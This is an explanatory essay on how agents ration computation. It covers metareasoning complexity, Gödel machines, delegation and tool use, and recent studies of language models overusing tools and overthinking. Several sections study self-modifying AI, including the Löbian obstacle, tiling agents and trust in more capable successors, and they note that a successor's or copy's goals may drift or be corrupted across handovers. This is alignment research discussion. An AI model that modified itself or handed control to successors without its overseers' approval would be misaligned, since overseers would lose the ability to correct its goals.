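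The machine handles the regress by treating the choice of how to think as part of the same problem as everything else it does. But until it finds its first proof, it divides its time between acting and searching for proofs in whatever way its designer chose, and the designer may have chosen poorly.

A Gödel machine has to ignore every improvement that it can't prove to be one. Gödel showed that any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, and a real machine will also run out of time or memory before it finds many of the proofs that do exist. Schmidhuber isn't worried by the unprovable statements, because he thinks humans couldn't do much in such cases either. However, engineers often replace a program with one that did better in tests, without proving anything. A Gödel machine could do the same only if its axioms let it prove that changes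 which test well are worth making.

A system that relies on proofs also has trouble proving that systems like itself are correct. Nobody can prove Hutter's algorithm correct within the proof system it uses, an observation Hutter credits to Peter van Emde Boas. Such a proof would show that the proof system contains no contradictions, and by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent system of this kind can't prove this about itself. Since the algorithm accepts only programs that it can prove correct, it would reject a copy of itself.

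A self-improving agent meets the same obstacle if its successor will also act on proofs. Before handing over control, the agent might want to prove that whatever its successor proves is true. Löb's theorem, which also causes the five-and-ten problem, prevents this when both use the same proof system. If the agent could prove "if P is provable, then P is true" for every statement P, it could prove every P, including false ones. It may be able to prove that a successor with a weaker proof system is reliable, but then each generation could prove less than the one before. An agent that judged successors by their record wouldn't need such a proof, but it would have to accept some risk of error.

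### Functions with no fastest program

In 1967 the computer scientist Manuel Blum proved that some problems have no fastest program. According to *Conspiracies between Learning Algorithms, Circuit Lower Bounds and Pseudorandomness* (2016), his speedup theorem implies that there is a function for which, if one program runs in time T(n) on inputs of length n, another runs in time proportional to the logarithm of T(n). Where the first program takes 2¹⁰⁰⁰ steps, the second might take a few thousand. The second program can be sped up in the same way, and so can every program after it. The lecture notes *Fundamentals of Computing* (2020) explain that the gain can be even larger, because the theorem still holds when the logarithm is replaced with any computable function that keeps growing, however slowly.

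An endless series of faster programs is possible even though the number of steps on a given input can't keep falling forever. Each program may be faster than the previous one only on inputs beyond a certain length, and that length grows as the series continues.

No agent could run the best program for such a function, because there isn't one. But Blum constructed the function artificially for his proof, and according to *Conspiracies between Learning Algorithms, Circuit Lower Bounds and Pseudorandomness*, no comparable result is known for a natural class of problems without unproven assumptions. *Fundamentals of Computing* also gives an older theorem about functions that no program can compute much faster than a chosen limit, except on a finite number of inputs, so some problems, unlike Blum's, do require a definite amount of computation.

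Blum's theorem doesn't contradict bounded optimality either, since a machine with fixed memory can hold only finitely many programs. The theorem could matter more to an agent that keeps adding memory. Hutter notes that the programs in Blum's series get longer as they get faster, and that no program can list them. Each time the agent expanded, it might have room for an even faster program, and it would never reach a final design. Hutter's algorithm avoids the problem by ignoring programs that have no proof of correctness.

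### Choosing what to think about

Conitzer and Sandholm, in *Definition and Complexity of Some Basic Metareasoning Problems*, study how hard it is to allocate limited computation in situations that most agents would face. In one example, a newspaper company has delivery trucks in three cities and a few hours to improve their routes by computer. It knows exactly how much it would save in each city after any number of hours of computing. With 5 hours, it can save at most 2.5, for instance by spending 3 hours on one city and 2 on another. With 6 hours, it can save 4 by spending all of them on the third city, which it would ignore if it had only 5.

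Conitzer and Sandholm prove that this kind of problem is NP-complete, which means that no known method always solves it quickly, and most computer scientists think none exists. The difficulty comes from algorithms that produce nothing until they have run for a minimum time. If every extra hour brought a smaller gain than the last, as with the planner and the memory in Omohundro's resource balancing, there would be a fast method. Real algorithms often don't behave like this, because they may need time to set up or may stop improving until they switch to a different technique.

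Uncertainty makes rationing harder. In another example, a robot can dig at one of three sites or not dig at all, which is worth 1. There is a 1 in 8 chance of gold, worth 5, at one site, and even chances of silver, worth 3, and copper, worth 2, at the other two. Digging and finding nothing is worth 0. The robot has 5 units of time for tests. The silver test takes 3 units and the other two take 2 each, and only the gold test can be wrong (1 time in 15). The best plan is to test for silver, then test for gold if there is silver and for copper if there isn't. The robot's average result depends on where it starts:

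| First test | Average result if the robot then does its best |
|---|---|
| Silver | 2.28 |
| Copper | 2.25 |
| Gold | 2.23 |
| No tests | 1.50 |

Conitzer and Sandholm prove that finding the best first test is NP-hard in general, even when each option has at most one simple test. In the robot's case, though, starting with the worst test would lose only about 2%.

A wrong choice can do more damage in their last example, where a robot comes to a gap in the floor that is equally likely to be a staircase, a hole or a canyon. Going down a staircase is worth 2 and jumping over a hole is worth 1, but the robot will be destroyed if it tries either in the wrong place. It therefore walks away, which is worth 0, unless it is certain what the gap is. It has time for two of three tests: checking whether it is inside a building, dropping something and listening for it to land, and trying to walk around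 the gap. If it drops something first and chooses the next test based on the result, it averages 5/12. If it starts with either of the other tests, it averages at most 1/3, a fifth less. Problems like this are PSPACE-hard, which theorists believe to be harder still.

### Typical cases and near misses

Conitzer and Sandholm say they don't intend their results as an argument against metareasoning. The results imply that probably no fast method can find the perfect answer every time, but they leave open how well an agent could do most of the time with an imperfect method.

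The writer Gwern Branwen makes a similar point about AI in general in *Complexity no Bar to AI*. People such as the technologist Ramez Naam argue that interesting problems get so much harder as they grow that extra intelligence would help less and less. Branwen replies that agents rarely need exact solutions to the worst cases. His main example is the travelling salesman problem, which is finding the shortest route through a set of cities. It is a standard example of a hard problem, yet people have found the exact answer for 85,900 cities. By 2007 they also had a route through 1,904,711 cities that was within 0.0474% of the shortest possible.

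The regress also matters less when a nearly optimal split scores almost as well as the best one. When each minute of metareasoning adds 0.3, an agent with 10 minutes gets at least 12.5 points from any split that gives metareasoning between 2 and 5 minutes, and the maximum is 13.33. Once the agent knows to stay in that range, thinking further about the split can gain it less than one point. A rough rule such as "spend a third of the time deciding how to work" is good enough, and the agent can learn such rules from experience. *Learning to select computations* treats reasoning as a series of moves, each with a penalty, that ends when the agent acts. An agent can then get better at choosing computations the same way it would at any other task that requires a series of decisions.

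More computing power helps some methods much more than others. Suppose the time an exact method needs doubles with each item added to a problem. A machine 1,000 times faster can handle only about 10 more items in the same time. If an approximate method takes time proportional to the square of the number of items, the same machine can handle about 32 times as many. A superintelligence could therefore still be unable to solve large scheduling problems exactly but find very good schedules for problems far too big for people.

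Branwen adds that an agent can change the problem instead of solving it. Warehouse owners, for example, put markings on the floor so that their robots can always locate themselves. An agent that found it hard to ration its thinking could similarly avoid algorithms with long setup times and choose ones whose results improve steadily, even if those were slightly slower.

Self-improvement may also get harder or reach a limit. Benthall (2015), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, argues that an agent can improve its predictions only up to a point by modifying itself. Its calculations can't be more accurate than perfect, it can't run faster than its hardware allows, and it has no intelligent way to choose better starting beliefs without outside data. He presents this as a reason, though not a decisive one, to doubt that an AI system could rapidly make itself superintelligent. It is a much weaker objection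 to the claim that such a system would become efficient, because an agent that has reached those limits has no better way to use its hardware. Benthall also suggests that each improvement may be harder to find than the last. If so, an agent that accounts for the resources that searching uses would stop before reaching those limits.

### Better than people, or optimal

All this makes it plausible that an AI system could ration its thinking far better than people do. But "better than people" is a weaker claim than "optimal" and supports fewer predictions. In Branwen's chess example, the program Komodo had a rating of 3358 in 2016, while Magnus Carlsen's peak was about 2882. Those ratings imply that Komodo would win about 94% of games against Carlsen and 99.8% of five-game matches. Someone who knew only the ratings could safely bet on Komodo, but couldn't conclude that it would find the best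 move in a particular position or that no other program could play better on the same computer.

The travelling salesman problem shows the difference between being close to optimal and being better than humans. If a route is within 0.0474% of the shortest possible, nobody, however clever, can shorten it by more than that. But if a delivery company's software plans routes that are on average 10% shorter than its human dispatchers' routes, another program might still be able to shorten the software's routes by another 20%. On some days, a dispatcher might even be able to improve the software's route.

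## When it pays an agent to hand its thinking to something else

A delivery company that wants better routes doesn't have to work them out itself. It can buy software, reuse last month's routes or hire another firm to plan them. An agent that rations its thinking has similar choices, because it can offload a problem instead of working on it. Offloading pays when

value of the recipient's answer − cost of getting it > value of the agent's own answer − cost of working it out.

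An agent deciding whether to hand off a problem should count the effort of describing it and checking the result, as well as whatever the recipient charges. In the earlier choice between actions A and B, using the 95% tool beat the agent's own calculation by 0.6, so the agent should have done the calculation itself if explaining the problem to the tool used up more than that.

### What different recipients save and add

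| Recipient | What the agent saves | Communication | Checking | Errors and aims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calculator or program | Long, exact work | Putting the problem in the right form | Little, if the program has a good record | It may solve the wrong problem exactly |
| Stored result or trained habit | Repeating old work | Finding the result and adapting it | Whether it still applies | It may be out of date |
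| Copy of the agent | Time, by working in parallel | Sharing background and combining results | A copy tends to miss the same mistakes | Its goals may drift apart from the agent's |
| Another agent | Work outside the agent's skills | Specifying the job | Hard if quality is hard to judge | It may want something else |
| Successor | All the later work it does better | Passing on goals | The agent can't foresee what it will do | A mistake may be permanent |

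An agent can save time, but not computation, by splitting a job among copies of itself. Suppose a job takes 100 hours, and n copies can split it evenly. Each copy spends 2 hours reading the background, and the agent spends 1 hour on each copy's results. The job then takes 100/n + 2 + n hours. Ten copies finish in 22 hours, while both 5 and 20 copies take 27. Using ten copies raises the total work from 100 hours to 130, so the agent should use them if it has a deadline, but not if it is short of computing power.

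A copy is also a poor checker. If an agent gets 10% of its answers wrong and an independent checker misses a tenth of those mistakes, 1% of the answers will still be wrong. A copy that reasons the same way might miss nearly all of the mistakes.

Whether an agent should delegate work to another agent depends largely on how easily it can specify and check that work. It is easy to confirm that a delivery route visits every customer and to measure its length, but much harder to confirm that no shorter route exists. Original research is harder still to delegate, because the agent may not know in advance which questions are worth asking. Explaining the background and judging the results might take so long that the agent would be better off doing the research itself or finding a helper that cares about the same questions.

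### Searching again or reusing old work

An agent facing a familiar kind of problem can search for a fresh answer or reuse earlier computation. Suppose a fresh answer takes 10 units of computation. Learning a general rule takes 600 units once, and applying it takes 2 units each time. The rule's occasional mistakes cause a loss equivalent to another 3 units per problem on average. Each use saves 10 − 2 − 3 = 5 units, so the agent recovers the 600 units spent on learning after 600 ÷ 5 = 120 uses.

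If the world changes so fast that the rule becomes useless after 100 problems, the agent should keep searching. If updates that take 1 unit per use can keep the rule current, each use saves only 4 units, and the agent needs 150 uses to break even.

One might expect abundant computing to favour fresh search, since an agent with plenty of it can afford to work everything out. But abundant computing also makes rules cheaper to learn, store and apply. If all computing costs fall to a tenth, the result depends on the rule's mistakes:

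| | Fresh answer | Learning the rule | Applying it | Loss from mistakes | Saving per use | Uses to break even |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original costs | 10 | 600 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 120 |
| A tenth of the costs, same mistakes | 1 | 60 | 0.2 | 3 | −2.2 | Never |
| A tenth of the costs, a tenth of the loss | 1 | 60 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 120 |

Abundant computing makes the rule obsolete if the rule stays as unreliable as before, but the break-even point doesn't move if the agent uses some of its extra computing to make the rule more accurate.

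One reason to still expect reuse to grow is that solved problems accumulate. If everything a society of AI systems has worked out is a ball, with new search happening only at its surface, then doubling the radius makes the surface four times as large and the interior eight times as large, so solved problems grow faster than new search. The systems can also share what they learn. If 1,000 copies each expect to need the rule three times, none of them should learn it for its own use alone. But if they share it, learning it takes 600 units and using it 3,000 times saves 15,000.

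Reusing stored answers still takes work. The systems have to find the right one, and old answers become harder to use as formats and surroundings change, much as old websites stop working in new browsers. A system far from the others, such as a probe in another galaxy, might have to solve a problem again because a reply would take too long to arrive.

The ball metaphor describes the number of problems, not the amount of computing. Suppose an agent looks up a million answers, using 1 unit of computing for each, and uses 10 million units on one new proof. It has reused old work in all but one of its decisions, yet about 91% of its computing went into search. An efficient superintelligence might therefore reuse old answers for most decisions and still use most of its computing to think through new problems. A stock answer wouldn't be enough to conclude that it had been careless.

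### Delegating to something smarter

Checking is hardest when the recipient is more capable than the agent. According to Arbital's *Vinge's Principle*, in domains too complicated for perfect play, less intelligent agents can't predict the exact moves of more intelligent ones. Its example is Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Anyone who could predict all of Deep Blue's moves could play at least as well by making them. Deep Blue's programmers therefore had to give up predicting its moves, even as they became more confident that it would win.

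A commenter on the entry objects that a person could predict Deep Blue's every move by working through its program on paper. Doing so would take far too long to be useful, so the principle holds for anyone with limited time.

An agent can reason about how the recipient works instead of predicting its moves. Yudkowsky, in *Vingean reflection*, points out that Deep Blue's programmers knew how it searched through possible moves, which gave them good reason to believe that it was trying to win and would do so effectively. But they had written the search themselves. An agent that found its successor by trying out millions of programs would have much less basis for such a belief.

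### Too little trust and too much

Löb's theorem prevents an agent that relies on proofs from proving that a successor using the same proof system is reliable. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) call this the Löbian obstacle in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*. Their "tiling" agents approve the construction of very similar agents, which approve further ones, so the design repeats like tiles on a floor. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI alignment nonprofit, returned to the subject in a technical report by Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares. MIRI's summary in *New report* (2015) describes an agent's reasoning about its own more capable future versions as one part of keeping self-improving AI in line with human interests.

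An agent can also trust its successors too much. Suppose it has to do a task at some point, and each day's version may put the task off if it can prove that a later version will do it. If every version accepts whatever later versions prove, today's version can reason that tomorrow's will either do the task or have a proof that a later one will. Each version can therefore put the task off, and it never gets done. *Problems of Self-reference in Self-improving Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* calls this the procrastination paradox. In the formal model it examines, simple designs either fall into the paradox or can't justify even obviously safe changes to themselves. The paper offers only partial solutions.

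Amin suggests in *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* that a program that modifies itself should be required to supply a proof with each modification. Checking a proof usually takes much less work than finding one, so an agent could let a smarter helper search for improvements and check only the proofs itself. This works for properties the agent can define exactly, such as never deleting a certain file. Writing down everything the agent wants its successor to care about would be much harder.

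### Trust based on probability

An agent that reasons with probabilities can avoid the Löbian obstacle, as the researcher Stuart Armstrong observed. It can treat a successor's conclusions as 99% reliable without claiming that everything the successor proves is true. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) builds on his observation. In that paper, an agent trusts a later version of itself if it would not prefer to modify that version when given the chance.

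Their simplest theorem is about an agent that decides in advance what it will do in every possible situation. If its results depend only on what it does, and not on how it thinks, it never strictly prefers a plan that includes modifying itself, because the original agent can plan to do whatever the modified one would do. Demski and colleagues find this unsatisfying because the later versions have nothing left to work out. No powerful agent could make all its decisions in one enormous calculation.

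A more realistic agent decides about one situation at a time, but it can then fail to coordinate with itself. In an example from Demski and colleagues, an agent presses a red or a green button, has its memory of the choice erased and then chooses again. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times and nothing otherwise. Let q be the probability it gives to its other choice being green. Pressing green is worth an expected 10q dollars and pressing red 5(1 − q), so it presses red whenever q is below one third, although green both times would be better. This agent would have a reason to modify itself. To prove that such agents trust themselves, Demski and colleagues have to assume that the agents never meet traps like this one, and they call that assumption unjustifiable. They present their theorems as sketches.

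An agent can judge its successors by their record instead of relying on a theorem, but the risk of error then builds up with each handover. If each handover has a 1% chance of corrupting the agent's goals, the goals have only about a 50% chance of surviving 69 handovers. But if successors get better at checking, so that each handover is half as risky as the last, the total risk never exceeds 2%. Probabilistic trust may therefore be enough in practice if successors get better at checking faster than their own successors get harder to check.

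### How much AI models gain from tools

Current language models face a simpler version of this choice when they can either work through a problem in writing or call a tool, such as a calculator, search engine or program that runs code. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *The Deterministic Horizon*, compared the two methods on puzzles that required rearranging a row of 8, 12 or 16 items by swapping neighbours. A puzzle's depth is the smallest number of swaps that solves it. They gave twelve models 5,000 puzzles under each of the main conditions.

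On puzzles deeper than 20 swaps, the models solved 17–42% by written reasoning and 76–94% with a solver that searches systematically for the answer. Other kinds of help did far less:

| Help | Gain over ordinary written reasoning, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Encouragement to reason for longer | 0.6–1.2 |
| Training one small model on 5,000 worked solutions | 0.9 |
| The number of swaps needed | 3.6–6.9 |
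| The exact solver | More than 50 |

Guo and colleagues explain the pattern by errors that become more likely as reasoning continues. For GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, they estimate a 2% chance of error per step, plus another 0.1 percentage points for each step already taken. The probability of d steps without an error is then at most about

e^(−0.02d − 0.0005d²),

which is 78% for 10 steps, 50% for 22 and 35% for 30. GPT-4o's measured results, 78% at depth 10 and 34% at depth 30, are close to this because Guo and colleagues fitted the formula to them. By the same formula, someone who needed 95% reliability could let the model do only about two steps without a tool. How soon an agent should offload therefore depends on how much an error would cost it.

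The solver was exact, but models using it still failed on between 6% (o3-mini) and 24% (Qwen-2.5-7B) of the puzzles. They put the puzzle in the wrong format, misread the solver's output or copied it incorrectly, and smaller models did this more often. A better solver would not have removed these errors, because they occurred in the communication between model and solver.

An exact solver is also the best case for offloading, since many real tools are less reliable. Guo and colleagues tested only tasks in which a single mistake makes the answer wrong, and no models released in 2026. They suspect a limit in the models' architecture, but their training experiment used only one small model, so newer models may keep track for much longer.

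### Whether models call tools at the right time

Zeng, You and colleagues (2026), in *The Tool-Overuse Illusion*, give a condition for when a tool call pays:

P(right with the tool) − P(right without it) > (λ/R) × (cost of using the tool − cost of answering without it).

R is the reward for a right answer, and λ sets how much costs matter. Suppose a right answer is worth 1 and a call costs 0.05 more than answering directly. The model should call the tool only if doing so raises its chance of being right by more than 5 percentage points. If it is right 95% of the time when answering directly and 97% with the tool, it should answer directly. But if it wrongly estimates its direct accuracy at 80%, the tool seems to add 17 points, and the model makes a call that loses 0.03 on average.

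Zeng and colleagues gave 16 models a set of school arithmetic problems, with and without a tool that runs code. For each model, they called a problem simple if the model got it right in at least half of eight attempts without the tool. These are the averages for the six models they class as frontier models, which include GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3:

| | Right without the tool | Right with the tool | Tool calls per problem |
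|---|---|---|---|
| Simple problems | 93.2% | 86.4% | 0.53 |
| Complex problems | 16.4% | 46.0% | 0.58 |

Luck may exaggerate both changes in accuracy. Zeng and colleagues seem to have sorted the problems into simple and complex using the same attempts they then compared with tool use. If so, the simple group would include some problems that a model had answered well by chance, and its score on those would probably have fallen on a second try even without the tool. But luck doesn't explain why the models called the tool almost as often on simple problems as on complex ones.

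In another test, they estimated what each model could do alone by collecting 1,024 answers to every problem. Qwen3-8B averaged 2.2 tool calls on problems it got right alone more than 90% of the time, but often called no tool at all on problems it got right less than 20% of the time. It overused tools on easy problems and underused them on hard ones, so simply discouraging tool use would have made the underuse worse.

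Part of the overuse comes from training. If developers reward only right answers, a call that improves accuracy even slightly raises the model's expected reward, however much computing it uses. Under this kind of reward, Qwen2.5-7B went from 2.2 calls per problem to 6.8. Zeng and colleagues then subtracted 0.05 from the reward for each call in a right answer. Calls fell by 66.7% in a 7-billion-parameter model and 60.7% in a 32-billion-parameter one, while average accuracy changed by about a point.

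*LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examines whether models lack the information they need to decide when to call a tool, or have it and fail to use it. Its benchmark, When2Tool, has 18 kinds of task, which test calculation, factual knowledge and following a procedure without slips. Easy tasks include naming the capital of France, and hard ones include multiplying numbers in the trillions. The paper tests six open models from the Qwen and Llama families. Llama-3.3-70B made 1,482 tool calls on 750 easy tasks.

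Telling the models that tools were expensive reduced calls on every kind of task, including those that required a tool. On easy tasks, the models made 0.55 fewer calls per task and their accuracy fell by 6.3 points. On hard tasks, they made only 0.35 fewer calls and their accuracy fell by 11.1 points. Asking a model to think first about whether it needed a tool could reduce accuracy even more, and do more harm than the waste it was supposed to prevent. Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy fell from 83.1% to 47.9% because it wrote that it would call a tool and then didn't make a valid call.

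Sun and colleagues then trained a simple classifier to predict which tasks a model would fail without a tool, using the model's internal state just before it began to answer. Given one task that needed a tool and one that didn't, the classifier ranked them correctly 89–96% of the time. It still scored 83–96% among tasks of the same difficulty level, which suggests it was detecting more than how hard a task looked.

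The classifier then chose an opening sentence for each reply, stating either that the model needed a tool or that it could answer directly. This cut tool calls by 38% and accuracy by only 1.7 points. The models therefore had information about whether they needed a tool but normally made poor use of it, so an agent can choose inefficiently even when it has the information to choose well.

Training can help a model use tools more selectively. In *AdaTIR* (Fang and Sun, 2026), the reward penalised tool calls only when the answer was right and the model solved the problem in more than a fifth of its attempts. The training method scores each attempt against others at the same problem, so when all of them are right, their scores differ only because of the penalty. A right answer with more calls than average would then count as a bad one, so Fang and Sun limited the penalty's effect.

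Compared with ordinary training, the method cut the tool calls of two Qwen2.5 models by 22.1–97.6%, depending on the test, and changed accuracy by between −2.4 and +3.3 points. On school arithmetic, the larger model's calls fell from 0.83 to 0.02 per problem, and its accuracy rose slightly. On AIME 2024, a much harder competition for secondary-school students, it still made 1.45 calls per problem, down from 2.02. The 3.3-point gain there is small, equivalent to one of the competition's 30 problems. With tools switched off, the model scored 4.8 points higher than the ordinarily trained one, so it had apparently learned to do some of the work it used to hand over.

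### People and their reminders

People also offload more than they should. In experiments published in 2020, the psychologist Sam Gilbert and his colleagues asked people to remember small tasks on a screen. Participants could rely on memory and earn full points for each task they remembered, or set reminders and earn fewer points per task. Suppose full points are 10 per task, and someone remembers 6 tasks out of 10 unaided and all 10 with reminders. Memory earns them 60 points, so reminders are worth using only if they earn more than 6 points per task. Participants tended to choose reminders even when relying on memory would have earned them more. People who underrated their memory showed this bias more strongly, much as Qwen3-8B called tools for problems it could already solve.

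In a follow-up study, Chhavi Sachdeva and Gilbert paid some participants according to their performance and gave others a flat fee. Paying for performance reduced the excess reminders but did not eliminate them. Participants probably used some of the excess reminders to avoid effort. A person who finds remembering unpleasant may reasonably give up a few points to avoid it.

A superintelligence would probably not repeat the cruder of these mistakes, since even small models largely stop calling a calculator for easy sums once calls affect their reward. Offloading is often efficient, but each time the agent has to estimate how well it would do alone, how well the recipient would do, and how much time and compute the exchange would take. It can learn these figures for a calculator it has used many times, but it may have to guess all three when it gives a recipient it has never used a problem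 it has never tried.

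## How well current AI models ration their reasoning

A language model can vary how much computation it uses even when it delegates nothing. Test-time compute is the computation a trained AI model uses while answering, mostly to generate reasoning text. Developers measure it in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. According to *Exstill* (2026), a paper on a chip for running language models, test-time compute that is used well can let a small model outperform one fourteen times its size on problems the small model can partly solve. OpenAI's reasoning models have effort settings from "none" to "max", and customers pay for reasoning tokens as they do for other output. At any setting, the model still determines how long it reasons about each question.

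### What efficient rationing looks like

An efficient model would stop reasoning about a question when the next stretch of reasoning was worth less than it cost. If several questions shared a budget, the model would move tokens away from questions that were easy or hopeless and towards those where they helped. Suppose a model has 6,000 tokens for three questions worth one point each, and its chance of answering correctly depends on how many tokens it uses:

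| Tokens used on the question | Easy question | Middling question | Hopeless question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 10% | 0% |
| 1,000 | 90% | 30% | 1% |
| 2,000 | 93% | 50% | 2% |
| 3,000 | 94% | 65% | 3% |
| 4,000 | 94% | 75% | 4% |
| 5,000 | 94% | 80% | 5% |

An equal split earns an average of 0.93 + 0.50 + 0.02 = 1.45 points. The best plan uses 1,000 tokens on the easy question and 5,000 on the middling one, which earns 1.70. If the model first uses 5,000 tokens on the hopeless question, it has only 1,000 left for the easy one and averages 1.05.

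If the model could save unused tokens, and 1,000 of them were worth 0.08 points elsewhere, it should stop working on the middling question after 4,000 tokens, because the next 1,000 would add only 0.05 points. The best split also depends on how many points each question is worth. If the hopeless question were worth 40 points, each 1,000 tokens would add 0.4 points and it should get most of the budget.

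### Dividing a budget between questions

A real model has no such table and has to guess how much reasoning each question will need. *Thinking Hard, Not Smart* (Fan, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested how well seven models do this by giving them exams of 5, 10 or 20 maths problems with one shared token budget. The prompt gave the budget and each problem's points, and told the model to maximise its total score. The model could skip problems or do them in any order. Five of the models were open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and the other two were versions of DeepSeek-V4, a more capable model released in 2026.

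The models mostly worked through the problems in order and used more tokens on the early ones. On a scale from −1 to 1, the correlation between a problem's position and the tokens it received was −0.17 in exams of 5 problems and −0.48 in exams of 20. The correlation between a problem's points and its tokens never averaged more than 0.11. As the exams grew from 5 problems to 20, the share of problems that the open models seriously attempted fell from 80% to 40%.

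To see whether the models chose the right problems, Fan and colleagues had each model attempt every problem separately with up to 40,960 tokens, then ranked the problems by points per token. In exams of 10 problems, 59% of the problems the models worked on were among those with the most points per token, the same as random choice would give, while 76% were among the earliest in the exam. The models spent about 32% of their tokens on problems that the same model had got wrong even with the 40,960-token limit. Some of these problems may still have been solvable, since a model that fails once might succeed on a second try.

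Poor rationing hurt the models most in long exams. On 20-problem exams, all seven models scored lower, by an average of 5 points, than when they solved each problem separately with an equal share of the tokens. On 5-problem exams, they scored 2.6 points higher with the shared budget. Asking the open models to plan first raised the share of problems they attempted in the longest exams from 40% to 54%, but they still gave little weight to how many points each problem was worth. The two DeepSeek-V4 models scored 16 to 19 points lower when the hardest and least valuable problems came first than when the easiest and most valuable did.

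When models face one problem at a time, they also use the most tokens where reasoning helps least. In *Reasoning Structure of Large Language Models* (2026), models averaged 4,000 to 11,000 tokens on trivial puzzles and 20,000 to 61,000 on the hardest. GPT-5 solved 5.7% of the hardest puzzles, and the three other models whose scores the paper discusses solved at most 1%.

### When further reasoning stops helping

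Zhou, Ling and colleagues (2026), in *When More Thinking Hurts*, measured what each extra stretch of reasoning adds. They controlled the length by inserting the word "Wait" whenever a model tried to finish early, and by cutting off its reasoning when the budget ran out. DeepSeek-R1-32B, one of their two models, got these results on 60 problems from AIME, the competition for secondary-school students:

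| Token budget | Accuracy | Average gain per 500 tokens since the previous row, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 28.2% | |
| 2,000 | 37.8% | 3.2 |
| 4,000 | 46.5% | 2.2 |
| 8,000 | 53.8% | 0.9 |
| 12,000 | 55.8% | 0.25 |
| 16,000 | 54.9% | −0.1 |

If 500 tokens were worth as much as one percentage point of accuracy, the best of these budgets would be 4,000 tokens. The drop in accuracy after 12,000 tokens is only about half a problem out of 60, so the evidence that gains level off is much stronger than the evidence that accuracy declines. On a second set of maths problems, the best budget ranged from 1,000 tokens for the easiest problems to 7,500 for the hardest.

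Extra reasoning can also make a model abandon a right answer. On one counting problem, DeepSeek-R1-32B had the correct answer, 220, after 4,000 tokens, then rechecked its work and changed the answer to 198. Zhou and colleagues report that harmful changes outnumber helpful ones beyond about 7,000 tokens. However, their counts don't fit their accuracy figures. From 12,000 tokens on, they list 79 changes from right to wrong and 24 from wrong to right, a net loss of 55 right answers, but the model had only about 33 to lose. The counts are therefore not a reliable measure of how often models abandon right answers, though the examples show that it happens.

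Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Past the Answer*, checked this by making models give an answer after every step of their reasoning. If a model reached the right answer and still had it at the end, they called the steps in between verbose overthinking, which wastes tokens but does no other damage. If the model ended with a wrong answer, they called the overthinking harmful. They tested five models that reason about images and two that they gave only text. These are the results for the text models on AIME and on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions:

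| Model and test | Right at the end | Right at some step | Average steps taken | Average steps when stopped at the first right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, GPQA | 55.8% | 77.9% | 125.5 | 28.9 |
| Qwen3, AIME 2025 | 58.3% | 91.7% | 372.5 | 29.9 |
| InternS1, GPQA | 64.4% | 84.7% | 177.1 | 30.9 |
| InternS1, AIME 2025 | 38.9% | 72.2% | 514.2 | 144.9 |

The gap between the first two columns of results is the rate of harmful overthinking, which ranged from 20% to 33%. In some of these cases, the model may only have guessed the right answer by luck and later dropped it, since a model that keeps switching between multiple-choice options will sometimes land on the right one. But luck can't easily explain the AIME results, because the answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. Among the image models, harmful overthinking was also more common on questions without options (24%) than on multiple-choice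 ones (11%).

A model can't simply stop at its first right answer, because it has no answer key to check against. Caldarella and colleagues tested a rule that an image model could follow, which was to stop once its answer had stayed the same for two steps. The rule cut the average reasoning from 17.2 steps to 5.1, but it also cut off reasoning that would have corrected mistakes. Accuracy fell from 66.5% to 63.2%, and harmful overthinking rose from 10.1% to 14.1%.

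*Don't Overthink, Don't Underthink* (Mia and Amini, 2026) compared three small models inside an agent that could use tools. On 500 maths problems, Phi-4-reasoning was right 92.4% of the time and Qwen3.5-4B 87.6%, but Phi-4-reasoning took 181 seconds per final answer and Qwen3.5-4B took 70. GPT-4.1 graded the reasoning and labelled 89% of Phi-4-reasoning's attempts as excessive. However, these labels come only from another model. Answers were also limited to 4,096 tokens, and Phi-4-reasoning hit that limit on 482 of the 500 problems. The experiment is therefore better evidence that long reasoning is slow than that it was unnecessary.

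### Training models to reason less

In *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models*, De Sabbata, Sumers and colleagues (2024) used the value of computation as a training reward. The reward for a piece of reasoning is the amount by which it raises the logarithm of the probability the model gives to the right answer, minus a penalty for each token. Before the penalty, raising this probability from 10% to 90% gets about 40 times the reward of raising it from 90% to 95%. The model wrote four pieces of reasoning for each question, and the researchers trained it on those with above-average rewards, repeating the process for five rounds.

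They compared the results with STaR, an earlier method that trains a model on any reasoning that leads to the right answer, whatever its length:

| Model | Accuracy with STaR | Accuracy with the token charge | Tokens with STaR | Tokens with the token charge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 47.4% | 50.1% | 223 | 171 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61.9% | 63.5% | 215 | 146 |

Penalizing token use cut it by 23% in the smaller model and 32% in the larger one, without reducing accuracy. The models also learned to reason less about questions they could answer without reasoning, so the reduction wasn't uniform. But both models were small, and their reasoning was only a few hundred tokens long.

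In *MetaCtrl*, Wen, Han and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model to supervise a reasoning model, which they left unchanged. The supervisor reads the reasoning at paragraph breaks and can let the reasoner continue, or instruct it to be more concise, skip unnecessary steps or finish. In training, a right answer earned 1 point and a wrong one lost 1. Only right answers could earn a bonus of up to 0.5 points, depending on how short the reasoning was compared with other right answers to the same problem.

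| Reasoning model | Accuracy alone | Accuracy with the supervisor | Fewer tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 53.3% | 59.0% | 47.3% |
| Qwen3-14B | 71.0% | 74.1% | 53.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 62.3% | 62.1% | 45.6% |

These figures are averages over four tests of maths and science. The supervisor had trained only with the 7-billion-parameter model. The savings don't include the supervisor's own computation, although Wen and colleagues report that the whole system also answers faster.

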